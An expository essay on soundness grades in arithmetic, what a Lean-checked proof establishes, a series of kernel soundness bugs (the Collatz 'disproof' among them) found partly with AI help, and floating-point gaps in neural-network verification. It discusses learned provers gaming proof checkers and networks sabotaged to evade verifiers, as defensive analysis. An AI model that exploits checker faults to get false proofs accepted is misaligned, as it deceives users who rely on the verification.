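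*A question about ω-consistent theories* (Isaacson, 2009) summarises an argument that Georg Kreisel published in 1955. The argument uses a sentence K that is equivalent to "PA + K is ω-inconsistent". If K were true, all the axioms of PA + K would be true, so PA + K would be sound and therefore ω-consistent. But that would make K false, which is a contradiction. Hence K is false, which means that PA + K is ω-consistent.

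Salehi shows that PA proves K equivalent to ¬ω-Con(PA), so PA + K and PA + ¬ω-Con(PA) are the same theory. If PA is ω-inconsistent, then so is PA + K, because it proves everything PA proves, and so K is true. Conversely, if K is true, then PA + K is ω-inconsistent. Adding a true Σ3 statement such as K to an ω-consistent theory leaves it ω-consistent, so PA must already have been ω-inconsistent.

Adding a true Σ3 statement to an ω-consistent theory T that contains PA leaves it ω-consistent. Suppose the statement is that some configuration lets the server answer every request, and that configuration 5 does so. For each request, T proves that the server answers it under configuration 5, because this is a true Σ1 statement. If someone adds to T the false axiom that no configuration works, the resulting theory also proves that configuration 5 fails on some request, so it is ω-inconsistent. But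 for any statement, adding at least one of the statement and its negation to T preserves ω-consistency, so adding the true statement must preserve it here.

This also explains why every Π3 theorem of T is true. If T proved a false one, its negation would be a true Σ3 statement, and adding that negation to T would produce a contradiction.

The guarantee does not extend to Σ3 theorems. If no deadline holds for every request, T can refute each proposed deadline by exhibiting a late answer. But if no configuration lets the server answer every request, refuting a configuration means showing that some request never gets an answer. This is a Σ2 statement, which T may fail to prove even if it is true. T can therefore falsely prove that a good configuration exists and remain ω-consistent, because it need not refute every candidate.

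ω-consistency also does not always distinguish a true statement from its negation. For example, PA + K and PA + ¬K are both ω-consistent, although only ¬K is true. Salehi also shows that the union of an increasing sequence of ω-consistent theories can be ω-inconsistent. The union of an increasing sequence of consistent theories, however, is always consistent, because a proof of a contradiction uses only finitely many axioms, so one of the theories would already contain them all.

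### When a theory is wrong about equivalences

An unsound theory can also mislead people who never rely directly on its false theorems. In the introduction to his 1931 paper, Gödel argued that his sentence is true because it says that it is unprovable, and it is unprovable. Lajevardi and Salehi (2023), in *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences*, point out that this argument can fail if the theory is unsound, because the equivalence between the sentence and its own unprovability is a theorem of the theory and so may be false.

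They construct a counterexample from any consistent theory T that contains Q and has a false theorem F. Let S be a sentence equivalent to "F is true if and only if S is unprovable in T". Since T proves F, it also proves that S is equivalent to "S is unprovable in T". As in Gödel's proof, it follows that T cannot prove S, because T is consistent. But F is false, so S is true only if T proves it. S is therefore false, even though T proves that it is equivalent to its own unprovability.

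A developer runs the same risk if she proves in T that two properties of a program are equivalent, confirms one of them by other means, and infers the other. Her inference is safe only if T is sound for statements as complex as the equivalence. This does not affect Gödel's formal results, and ω-consistency is enough to make the informal argument valid for Π1 sentences such as his.

### Tarski's theorem

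Arithmetic can express consistency, 1-consistency and ω-consistency, because all three can be stated in terms of which proofs exist. It cannot express soundness in general, because the logician Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic holds of exactly the numbers that encode true arithmetical sentences.

Suppose there were such a formula, True(x). The method that produces Gödel's sentence would produce a sentence L equivalent to ¬True(ℓ), where ℓ is the number that encodes L. L is a formal version of the liar paradox, "this sentence is false". If L is true, True(ℓ) holds, so L is false. If L is false, True(ℓ) fails, so L is true. Both cases are impossible, so no such formula exists.

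No arithmetical formula picks out the sound theories. Such a formula would also define truth, which arithmetic cannot do, because Q plus an axiom A is sound exactly when A is true. Salehi notes that this is enough to separate ω-consistency from soundness, since ω-consistency is definable in arithmetic. If the two were the same, Kreisel's sentence K would be a liar sentence.

Defining truth for a single level causes no such paradox. Salehi and Seraji note that for each n above 0, a Σn formula defines truth for Σn statements. The corresponding liar sentence states that it is not a true Σn statement, and it is true because it is not a Σn statement.

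Arithmetic can express Σn-soundness for each fixed n, but no single arithmetical formula covers every n. Set theory, which is richer, defines truth for all arithmetical statements and proves that PA is sound. Within arithmetic, the closest substitute is a reflection principle, an infinite list of axioms of the form "if T proves A, then A".

### The grades compared

The table applies to theories in the language of arithmetic that contain Q.

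| Grade | What it rules out | Theorems it guarantees | What the developer can newly rely on | Form of the claim that a theory has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple consistency | Proving a statement and its negation | Π1 | "The program never writes outside its buffer" | Π1 |
| 1-consistency | Proving that a program halts when it runs forever | Σ1 and Π2 | "The program halts on input 7"; "the server answers every request" | Π2 |
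| ω-consistency | Proving that an exception exists while proving of each number that it is not one | Σ2 and Π3 | "Some fixed deadline holds for every request" | Π3 |
| Soundness | Proving anything false | All | "Some configuration lets the server answer every request" | Not expressible in arithmetic |

Σ3-soundness has no row because it does not fit into this order. PA + ¬ω-Con(PA) is ω-consistent but not Σ3-sound, while some ω-inconsistent theories are Σ3-sound.

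The grades that guarantee the most are also the hardest to test. Suppose a developer had a device that correctly reported whether any given program halts. No program can do this, but imagining the device helps compare the grades. She could find out whether a theory is consistent by asking the device one question, namely whether a search for a proof of 0 = 1 in that theory halts.

The device would not settle whether the theory is 1-consistent. The developer could list the theory's theorems of the form "this program halts" and use the device to check each one. She would eventually find a false theorem if there were one, but if all were true, the search would never end. She might not even be able to confirm a violation of ω-consistency, because she would have to establish that each of infinitely many statements has a proof.

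A stronger device, which could also decide whether programs that use the first device halt, could decide whether a theory is 1-consistent. A third device, stronger than the second in the same way, could decide whether a theory is ω-consistent. But no finite number of such steps would produce a device that could decide soundness for every theory.

People therefore justify soundness by arguing that the axioms are true and that the rules preserve truth. This method can't be applied to a learned system's set of assertions, because it has no axioms to examine. Soundness is also harder to test than consistency, because counting false assertions, unlike counting contradictions, requires an answer key.

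An assumption weaker than soundness is often enough. *Lévy-Montague reflection is Π¹₁-conservative over WKL₀* (2026) shows that adding a certain principle to a weak theory produces no new theorems of a particular kind. This claim is Π2, because it says that for every proof of such a theorem in the larger theory, there is a proof in the original one. It is therefore enough to assume that second-order arithmetic, a much stronger theory about numbers and sets of numbers, is 1-consistent.

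### Equiconsistency

Logicians often compare a new theory with one that people already trust. Two theories are equiconsistent if the consistency of each implies the consistency of the other. Equiconsistency with a trusted theory is weak evidence that the new theory's theorems are true.

For example, PA and PA + ¬Con(PA) are equiconsistent. But if they are consistent, the second proves the false statement that a search for a contradiction in PA halts.

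Someone who doubts that PA is consistent may find this example unconvincing. Solovay (2004), in *PA is consistent*, suggests using the much weaker theory Q instead. Adding the statement "Q is inconsistent" to Q also gives a consistent theory that proves a falsehood, and showing this requires only primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak theory that few people dispute.

Equiconsistency with a trusted theory therefore supports only the first row of the table. If the trusted theory is consistent, the new theory's Π1 theorems are true, but its theorems stating that a program halts may be false.

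A common way to prove relative consistency is to interpret one theory in another, which means translating the first theory's statements so that its theorems become theorems of the second. The translation need not preserve meaning. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple theory of ancestors that can be interpreted in arithmetic, even though ancestors are not numbers. Likewise, a statement about numbers might, once translated, be about objects other than the standard numbers.

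### What a Lean theorem says about numbers

This distinction matters for Lean, which checks proofs that people or AI systems write. Lean's logic is a type theory, in which each statement is a type and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Most mathematicians instead take ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, as their foundation.

Benjamin Werner showed in 1997 how to build models of ZFC inside a type theory like Lean's. These models can contain any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove they exist. In 2019 Mario Carneiro built a model of Lean's type theory inside set theory with inaccessible cardinals. Together, these constructions show that Lean's logic is equiconsistent with ZFC plus, for each n, an axiom that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals.

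In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) consider a mathematician who accepts ZFC∞ and receives a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture. The conjecture is that beyond every number there is a prime p for which p + 2 is also prime. It is a Π2 statement, like "this server answers every request", because a finite calculation can check whether a number is prime. A consistent theory can prove a false Π2 statement, so equiconsistency does not entitle the mathematician to believe the conjecture.

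Bresolin and Mamino close this gap by proving that Lean's logic and ZFC∞ have the same theorems in the language of second-order arithmetic. This language can express every claim in the table and much of the mathematics of real numbers, but not statements about all functions from real numbers to real numbers. If the mathematician accepts what ZFC∞ proves, she should therefore accept the twin prime conjecture.

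The result depends on translating each statement as users expect. In set theory, 0 is the empty set and each later number is the set of all smaller ones. In Lean, the numbers are the objects of a type called Nat, which starts with zero and has a successor operation. The translation matters because Lean can also construct a model of ZFC in which "ZFC is inconsistent" holds, and the "numbers" of that model satisfy a statement that is false of Nat.

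Suppose ZFC∞ proves a statement about numbers. The proof uses finitely many axioms, so it needs only finitely many inaccessible cardinals, and Werner's construction provides a suitable model inside Lean. Bresolin and Mamino show that the numbers of this model correspond one to one with the objects of Nat, that addition and multiplication agree, and that the sets of numbers match. The statement therefore holds of Nat. Bresolin and Mamino have also checked this part of the argument in Lean.

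Conversely, suppose Lean proves the statement. Carneiro's model represents a true statement by a one-element set and a false one by the empty set, and a Lean proof supplies the element. The model's version of the numbers again corresponds to the standard one in set theory, so ZFC∞ proves the statement too.

Lean users had already discussed the idea. In *Do Lean and Set theory prove the same arithmetic facts?* (Rute and Olšák, 2025), Rute said he had more or less taken the agreement for granted and was having second thoughts. He and Olšák then sketched essentially this argument, based on matching the numbers in the two models.

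Because of this agreement, any grade in the table that holds for ZFC∞ also holds for Lean's logic, since the grades depend only on which arithmetical statements a theory proves. If ZFC∞ is 1-consistent, every program that Lean's logic proves to halt does halt. If every arithmetical theorem of ZFC∞ is true, so is every arithmetical theorem of Lean's logic.

But the result does not show that ZFC∞ has any of these properties. If ZFC∞ proved that some endless program halts, Lean's logic would prove it too. The mathematician therefore still has to trust the set theory, but only as far as her conclusion requires. To rely on a proof of the twin prime conjecture, she needs ZFC∞ only to be 1-consistent, whether or not inaccessible cardinals exist.

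Lean arranges its types in levels called universes. Carneiro says in Rute and Carneiro (2024) that a proof using n universes holds in ZFC with about n inaccessible cardinals. A proof that uses only the lowest universes therefore assumes little more than ordinary set theory.

Bresolin and Mamino's theorem concerns Lean's logic as Carneiro described it in 2019. Carneiro explains that the current version, Lean 4, has extra features that significantly affect the theory, so his original soundness proof no longer applies to it directly. Later work by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of the changes.

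## Learned provers behind a proof checker

A learned system can be wrong most of the time and still produce theorems that people can rely on, if a separate program checks each proof. A rejected proof counts as no answer rather than a wrong one. Checking does not help the system find more proofs. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the other 99 still fail, but the user can discard them without reading them.

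Learned systems now write proofs that nobody has time to read. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. By comparison, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, Hales's theorem about the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 years of human work and has about 500,000 lines (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

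### From source text to kernel

Suppose a model writes a Lean file to prove that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. The file contains the statement and usually a script of commands, called tactics, such as "use induction on n, then simplify".

A program called the elaborator reads the file, fills in details the author left out, such as the type of n, and runs the tactics. These tactics produce a proof term, an object that spells out every step in Lean's logic. Since a statement in this logic is a type and a proof is an object of that type, the kernel checks the proof by working out the type of the term and comparing it with the statement. If they match, the kernel records the theorem and later proofs can use it.

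A tactic can be a long program with bugs in it without endangering the result. *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the release notes from Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, lists a bug in an automated tactic called grind, which could treat two forms of the same value as different. In one case grind produced an invalid proof, which the kernel rejected. The kernel likewise rejects invalid proofs written by a language model.

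Protecting against deliberate deception takes more than protecting against mistakes, because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it and may interfere with the kernel. Lean FRO's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit faults or mislead the user. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is a sensible precaution even if no model intends to deceive anyone, because training that rewards accepted proofs also rewards any false proofs the checker accepts.

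For such proofs, Lean FRO recommends comparator, a tool that compares the theorem with a statement the user supplies, checks which axioms the proof uses, and rechecks the exported proof in a separate process. The user can also give the exported proof to an independent kernel, a different program that implements the same logic. The main one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Another, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, is written in Lean.

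### What the user still has to trust

A developer who receives a checked theorem no longer has to trust the model, the elaborator or the tactics. She still has to trust:

- the logic, which might prove false statements even if a program follows its rules perfectly
- the axioms that the proof uses, normally three standard ones
- the kernel, which might fail to follow the rules
- the compiler, runtime system, arithmetic library and hardware on which the kernel depends
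- the formal statement, including every definition in it.

Hales's case for Lean's reliability starts with the logic. In 1901 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the idea of the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Set theory avoids it with axioms that rule out such a set, and type theory makes the definition a syntax error. Hales reassures mathematicians used to set theory by citing Werner's translations between the two theories. Lean's logic is equiconsistent with a strong but well-studied set theory, so a contradiction in one would mean a contradiction in the other. This is good evidence that the logic is consistent, but a program that implements it can still contain mistakes.

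The axioms are easier to inspect, because Lean can list the ones behind any theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why a user should look at the list. The security firm wrote a few lines of Lean that "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean displayed its usual check marks beside them. The kernel worked correctly, but Lean also lets a proof trust the result of a compiled program, which is faster than having the kernel do the calculation. In this case, a compiled function for splitting text gave a result that contradicted its logical definition. Trusting a compiled program adds an axiom, however, and that axiom appeared in the list. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch within five days.

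### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

A more serious failure occurred in July 2026, when the kernel itself accepted a false proof about the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. This is a Π2 statement, like "this server answers every request", because it has the form "for every starting number, there is a number of steps after which the procedure has reached 1". Nobody has found a counterexample despite extensive testing.

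On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with the help of AI. It had no gaps marked for later completion, and both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, from which any statement follows, and reported the problem. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, gives this chronology in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), posted on 1 August. His team pushed a fix one hour after the report. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), dated the same day, announced the corrected version and warned that the fault could be exploited even through comparator.

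The official kernel did not check the types of certain arguments that a recursive type definition accepts but never uses. nanoda did check them, but the old version had an unrelated fault. Jeremy Chen had reported that fault, and it was fixed a week before the report about Lean. The disproof needed both faults to pass both programs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested instead that models had recently become good enough to find such faults.

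De Moura calls the problem "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory". In other words, Lean's rules forbid the disproof, but the kernel failed to enforce one of them. The developers could therefore restore the missing check without changing the logic, and valid proofs would still pass. If the rules had allowed the disproof, every kernel that followed them correctly, including independent ones, would have accepted it. The developers would then have had to change the logic, and some theorems might have lost their proofs.

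The fault also affected lean4lean, because Carneiro had modelled its treatment of recursive types on the official kernel's. He is proving that lean4lean follows Lean's logic, but the proof did not yet cover this part. De Moura says completing the proof would have revealed the fault.

A mathematician who receives a disproof of the Collatz conjecture can also ask for a starting number whose sequence never reaches 1. If the sequence enters a loop that excludes 1, a finite calculation confirms the counterexample without Lean. If the sequence grows forever, no finite calculation can confirm it, and she depends on a proof.

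### What the search for more faults found

In March 2026, an audit that used Claude produced seven proofs of False in Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq, but none in Lean's official kernel. On 22 July, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced that Patrick Hulin had found a fault in Lean with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The fault did not affect comparator, because an exploit had to run in the same process as the kernel. The Collatz disproof appeared three days after the announcement.

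Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found more mistakes. Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, includes twelve changes to the kernel. Five fix definite soundness bugs, including Hulin's bug and the Collatz bug, and a sixth fixes a possible one. The rest fix lesser problems or add precautionary checks. Two of the five definite bugs, including the Collatz bug, could mislead someone who used comparator without an independent kernel.

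Selsam and OpenAI's internal models had found three more ways to prove False by 21 August, when Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) announced the fixes. In the first, the kernel's result when checking whether two expressions were equal could depend on its earlier checks. nanoda rejected the false proofs that exploited this. In the second, the kernel failed to reject an ill-formed expression, and nanoda accepted the same false proof. The third was in Lean's runtime system rather than the kernel's logic. A counter could overflow and corrupt the memory that the kernel used, but only on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected. The release also requires a newer version of the arithmetic library, because older versions could give wrong results in rare cases.

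A kernel that accepts one proof of False will accept a proof of any statement, by explosion. Before these fixes, the set of statements that Lean's kernel could be made to accept was therefore inconsistent in the logician's sense. The library theorems were not in doubt, because ordinary proofs are very unlikely to trigger any of these faults. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) notes that the last three need deliberately constructed input and matter only for proofs from untrusted sources. The kernel's reliability thus depends on who or what writes the proofs, because a learned prover that tries anything the kernel might accept tests it much harder than a mathematician who wants to know whether her theorem is true.

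### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

Even a perfect kernel checks only that the proof establishes the statement in the file. If a developer wants to know whether a program ever writes outside its 64-byte buffer, but the model's formal statement describes a 128-byte buffer, a valid proof would not rule out writes past the 64th byte. The kernel also doesn't check whether the running program matches its formal description.

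Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, gives a simple example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Suppose someone states Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ". In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, although nobody can prove it.

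Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. In January 2026 Tomas Skrivan raised an example on the Lean users' forum. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids, and a famous problem asks whether their smooth solutions always last forever. One Lean version of the problem recorded how long a solution lasts as a real number and required that number to be infinite. No real number is infinite, so under this definition no solution lasts forever, whatever the equations are. A short, valid proof could therefore "settle" the question, and a kernel would correctly accept it.

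A Lean expert can usually compare a formal statement with the intended one, but the definitions behind it can be long. Buzzard discusses the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The company Axiom Math announced a Lean formalization of it in October 2026. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Many of these define the sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

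He thinks the strongest evidence that this statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. This reasoning works for one kind of error. If a mistaken definition left a sporadic group off the list, the statement would be false and should have no proof. But if a mistaken definition made one entry cover too many groups, the statement would be weaker than the real theorem and easier to prove, so someone still has to read the definitions to rule that out.

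In other cases the formal theorem is correct but is not the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code and says that for around 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the main theorem, but a reader who sees only that a paper "comes with Lean code" might assume that it does.

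### When the Lean proof differs from the written proof

A written proof can also be wrong when the theorem and its Lean proof are both correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof that wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0, and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without being asked to, and Lean accepted the result. The Lean proof establishes the claim but does not support the argument the user supplied.

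Bastounis and colleagues then compared the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which shows that a smooth solution can break down in finite time when an external force acts on the fluid. One lemma in the written proof bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean result uses m + 5. Both proofs add up infinitely many terms, one for each frequency k. The Lean proof needs the extra derivative because its terms shrink like 1/|k|⁴, while those in the written proof shrink like 1/|k|³.

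The written and Lean versions of a bound on the effect of pressure also differ, both in the formula and in the argument for it. The written version uses only one measure of the difference between two solutions, while the Lean version also uses a measure of how quickly that difference varies in space.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct despite these discrepancies, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that a reader can't conclude that each written lemma is correct just because Lean accepted the final theorem. They are right, and this matters to mathematicians who want to reuse the m + 4 bound in other work. It doesn't affect someone who needs only the theorem, since the weaker m + 5 bound was evidently enough for the Lean proof.

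They attribute such mismatches to the procedure, in which a model uses the written proof as a guide and revises its Lean version until Lean accepts it. Nothing checks whether the reasoning has stayed the same, so the model may repair an error or replace an argument and still succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is harder in general than deciding whether programs halt, because resolving an ambiguity in a mathematical text can require solving problems arbitrarily high in the arithmetical hierarchy. This result rules out a program that translates every possible text faithfully, but people can still compare a particular lemma with its translation, as the three of them did.

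A more careful approach is to formalise the written argument step by step and report the differences. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), a paper written largely by AI systems, has a Lean counterpart for nearly every numbered definition, statement and proof step. An accompanying file lists where the two versions differ in form, such as where only the Lean version has an explicit constant. Where the argument relies on an unformalised result from another paper, the Lean theorem takes that result as a hypothesis. Readers can therefore see which parts of the text Lean has checked and which still depend on outside results. The human author checked the main formal definitions and statements.

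### Buzzard's tests for AI-written code

Buzzard proposes four questions for anyone who hears that an AI-written proof "is checked in Lean". Does the formal statement match the intended one? Does the code compile? Does the proof use only the expected axioms? Does a second kernel accept it? He stresses that for many of OpenAI's papers, nobody had yet worked through these questions, though he has no reason to expect failures.

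Compiling a proof can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He declined to make any claims about the proof until the code had compiled on a machine Anthropic lent him, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, because code from an unknown source could in theory delete his files. Anthropic had itself rechecked the 29,511 theorems on which the final one depends.

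*The Footprint Moved*, on the personal website Artificial Wasteland, applies the four questions to 26 Lean files behind results that the site had called machine-checked. Two of the files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. Eight theorems in the others now relied on the axiom of choice, which the site's published lists of axioms did not mention. One theorem about even numbers, with a one-line proof, depends on two standard axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and three in Lean 4.36.0, although its file is the same, because the newer version finds a different proof of a fact that the theorem uses. The theorem means the same as before, but a report that lists a proof's axioms should give the version of Lean that produced the list.

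### What a checked proof is evidence of

When the kernel accepts a proof, the user has evidence that the formal statement follows from the listed axioms in Lean's logic. If the statement is about numbers, and the logic is sound for statements of that form, she also has evidence that it is true. She learns very little about the reliability of the model's other answers, because the model may have failed a thousand times before finding this proof.

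How convincing an accepted proof is depends partly on how likely the statement was beforehand. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that a mathematician thinks there is a 1% chance that the Collatz conjecture is false and has a disproof. She expects a certain model to find the disproof with probability 1% if there is one, and to produce a false disproof that the kernel accepts with probability 0.01% if there isn't. The chance of getting a genuine disproof is then 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the chance of getting a false one that the kernel accepts is 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.000099. If the kernel accepts a disproof, the two explanations are about equally likely, so she should be undecided even though the checker is very good. For a theorem that she already thought 99% likely to be true and provable, an accepted proof would give odds of 9,900 to 1 in its favour at the same rates.

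A second, independent kernel rejects some of the false proofs that the first one accepts. If it would reject nine out of ten of them but accepts the Collatz disproof, the probability that the disproof is genuine rises from about 50% to 91%.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that second checkers are worth the effort. On 30 July he wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the further faults that Selsam had found by then. Testers produced these cases on purpose, so they show that a second kernel can catch a false proof, but not how often it would catch one submitted in earnest.

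Paulson's other, stronger criticism is that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle constructs recursive types and functions from a few basic principles outside its kernel, so a mistake in that code cannot produce a contradiction. Lean builds recursive types into its kernel, and the Collatz fault was in that part. Several other fixes in Lean 4.33.0 concern the same part. Paulson concedes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommends even simpler systems such as HOL Light to anyone concerned mainly with soundness.

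A second kernel also helps less if it has the same faults as the first. If two kernels each accepted one false proof in a thousand, independently of each other, both would accept only one in a million. But developers who follow the same design may make the same mistake, as the faults that Lean's kernel shared with lean4lean and nanoda show. And a prover that can test its output against both kernels may keep searching until it finds a false proof that both accept. The Collatz disproof passed both because it exploited a separate fault in each.

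Lean's developers have responded with more kernels and with proofs about them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean 4.35.0 has a command that rechecks a project in a sandbox, with an option to run four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision, and proved that every collection of definitions and theorems it accepts has a model in set theory. If the set theory is consistent and the compiled program behaves as its source code specifies, con-leche can never accept a proof of False. The proof about con-leche rules out mistakes such as the missing check behind the Collatz disproof. The official kernel checked that proof, so some reliance on the official kernel remains. con-leche takes about 100 seconds on eight processor threads to check Mathlib, Lean's main library of nearly 300,000 theorems.

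Lean's compiler and runtime could still introduce an error, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and then proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A false proof that exploited a fault in Lean's compiler would probably not pass con-ron, because con-ron uses a different compiler. A user who has kept an older proof can check it with these new kernels without using the model again.

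Checking a proof with more kernels cannot reveal that its statement is not the intended one. Artificial Wasteland ran six kernels on its 26 files, and all six accepted every file. Yet thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files prove, and finding them required comparing the text with the code.

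## When a proved property does not hold of the running system

People can prove theorems about a learned system itself, as well as check the proofs it writes. A typical theorem is that changing an image by less than some amount ε never changes the label a network gives it. Engineers call this property robustness, and a program that tries to prove it is a verifier. The verifier analyzes a mathematical description of the network, so a property it proves may not hold for the program that users depend on, which runs on a chip.

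### Interval bounds for a two-neuron network

Suppose a small network decides from two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, whether a machine is safe to run. Its first neuron computes x₁ + x₂ and its second computes x₁ − x₂, and each outputs its result, or 0 if the result is negative. The score is the first output minus the second, and the network answers "safe" if the score is positive.

For the readings 1 and 0.5, the neurons output 1.5 and 0.5, so the score is 1 and the answer is "safe". A developer wants to know whether the answer could change if each reading were off by up to 0.1. Even for this network, the usual 32-bit number format allows about 13 trillion pairs of readings in that range, and a network that takes images has hundreds or thousands of inputs.

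A verifier can avoid testing them by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers.

| Quantity | At the given readings | Readings off by up to 0.1 | Readings off by up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| First neuron | 1.5 | 1.3 to 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| Second neuron | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0 to 1.1 |
| Score | 1 | 0.6 to 1.4 | −0.2 to 2.1 |

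The lower bound on the score is the lowest first output minus the highest second output. For errors of up to 0.1, this is 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, so the answer is always "safe" and the verifier can certify it.

For errors of up to 0.3, the lower bound is negative, so the verifier returns "unknown". The claim is still true, because the score never falls below 0.4. The bound is too low because it combines a first output that requires x₁ = 0.7 with a second output that requires x₁ = 1.3. If the verifier splits the range of x₁ at 1 and bounds each half separately, the lower bound is 0.1 in both halves, which proves the claim. Leading verifiers automate this splitting, a method called branch and bound.

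In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier sound if every claim it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies every true claim. Interval bounds without splitting are sound but incomplete. Soundness does not make the network's label correct. If the machine is in fact dangerous at these readings, the certificate guarantees that the network gives the same wrong answer for all nearby readings. It guarantees nothing about readings outside the range.

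### Rounding and the order of operations

The calculation above uses exact arithmetic, but a chip stores each value in a fixed number of bits and rounds the result of each operation. In the 32-bit floating-point format, the next number after 2²⁴ is 2²⁴ + 2, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ again. The chip therefore computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ as 0, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 as 1.

Rounding can break a property that is easy to prove in exact arithmetic. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks apply to the output of a neuron. Over the real numbers, SoftSign never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.9374999 at x = 15.000003.

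Many verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The resulting range contains the exact score, but it may not contain the score the deployed network computes. For example, in 32-bit floating point, a verifier that evaluates 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 from left to right gets the range from 1 to 1, since no step needs rounding. A chip that adds the 1 before subtracting gets 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 is rounded to 2²⁴.

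Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds hold for the deployed network if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations as the network. If the order can vary, the bounds may not contain the computed value. The order often varies in practice, and *TAO* (2025) lists some of the causes, including how parallel hardware adds long sums and how software merges operations to save time.

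To test existing verifiers, Szász and colleagues altered networks that recognise handwritten digits so that their behaviour depended on the precision or order of the arithmetic. One altered network labelled 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. The team ran eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on four altered networks. Every verifier missed the hidden behaviour in at least the same two networks. One was the network that depended on precision. The other never showed its hidden behaviour in any of the eight environments the team tried, so that failure is only a possibility so far. The precision failure is a practical risk for anyone who verifies a network in one number format and runs it in another.

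These networks were sabotaged, so they don't show how much rounding matters for ordinary ones. Murray (2026) studied this in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, using a certifier that has been formally proved correct and calculates with exact fractions. It uses a bound L on how much the score can change per unit of change in the input, and certifies a label against input changes of length up to ε if the winning score leads by more than L × ε. For the two-neuron network, L is 2 and the score is 1 above the threshold, so this method certifies the answer against any change of length less than 0.5.

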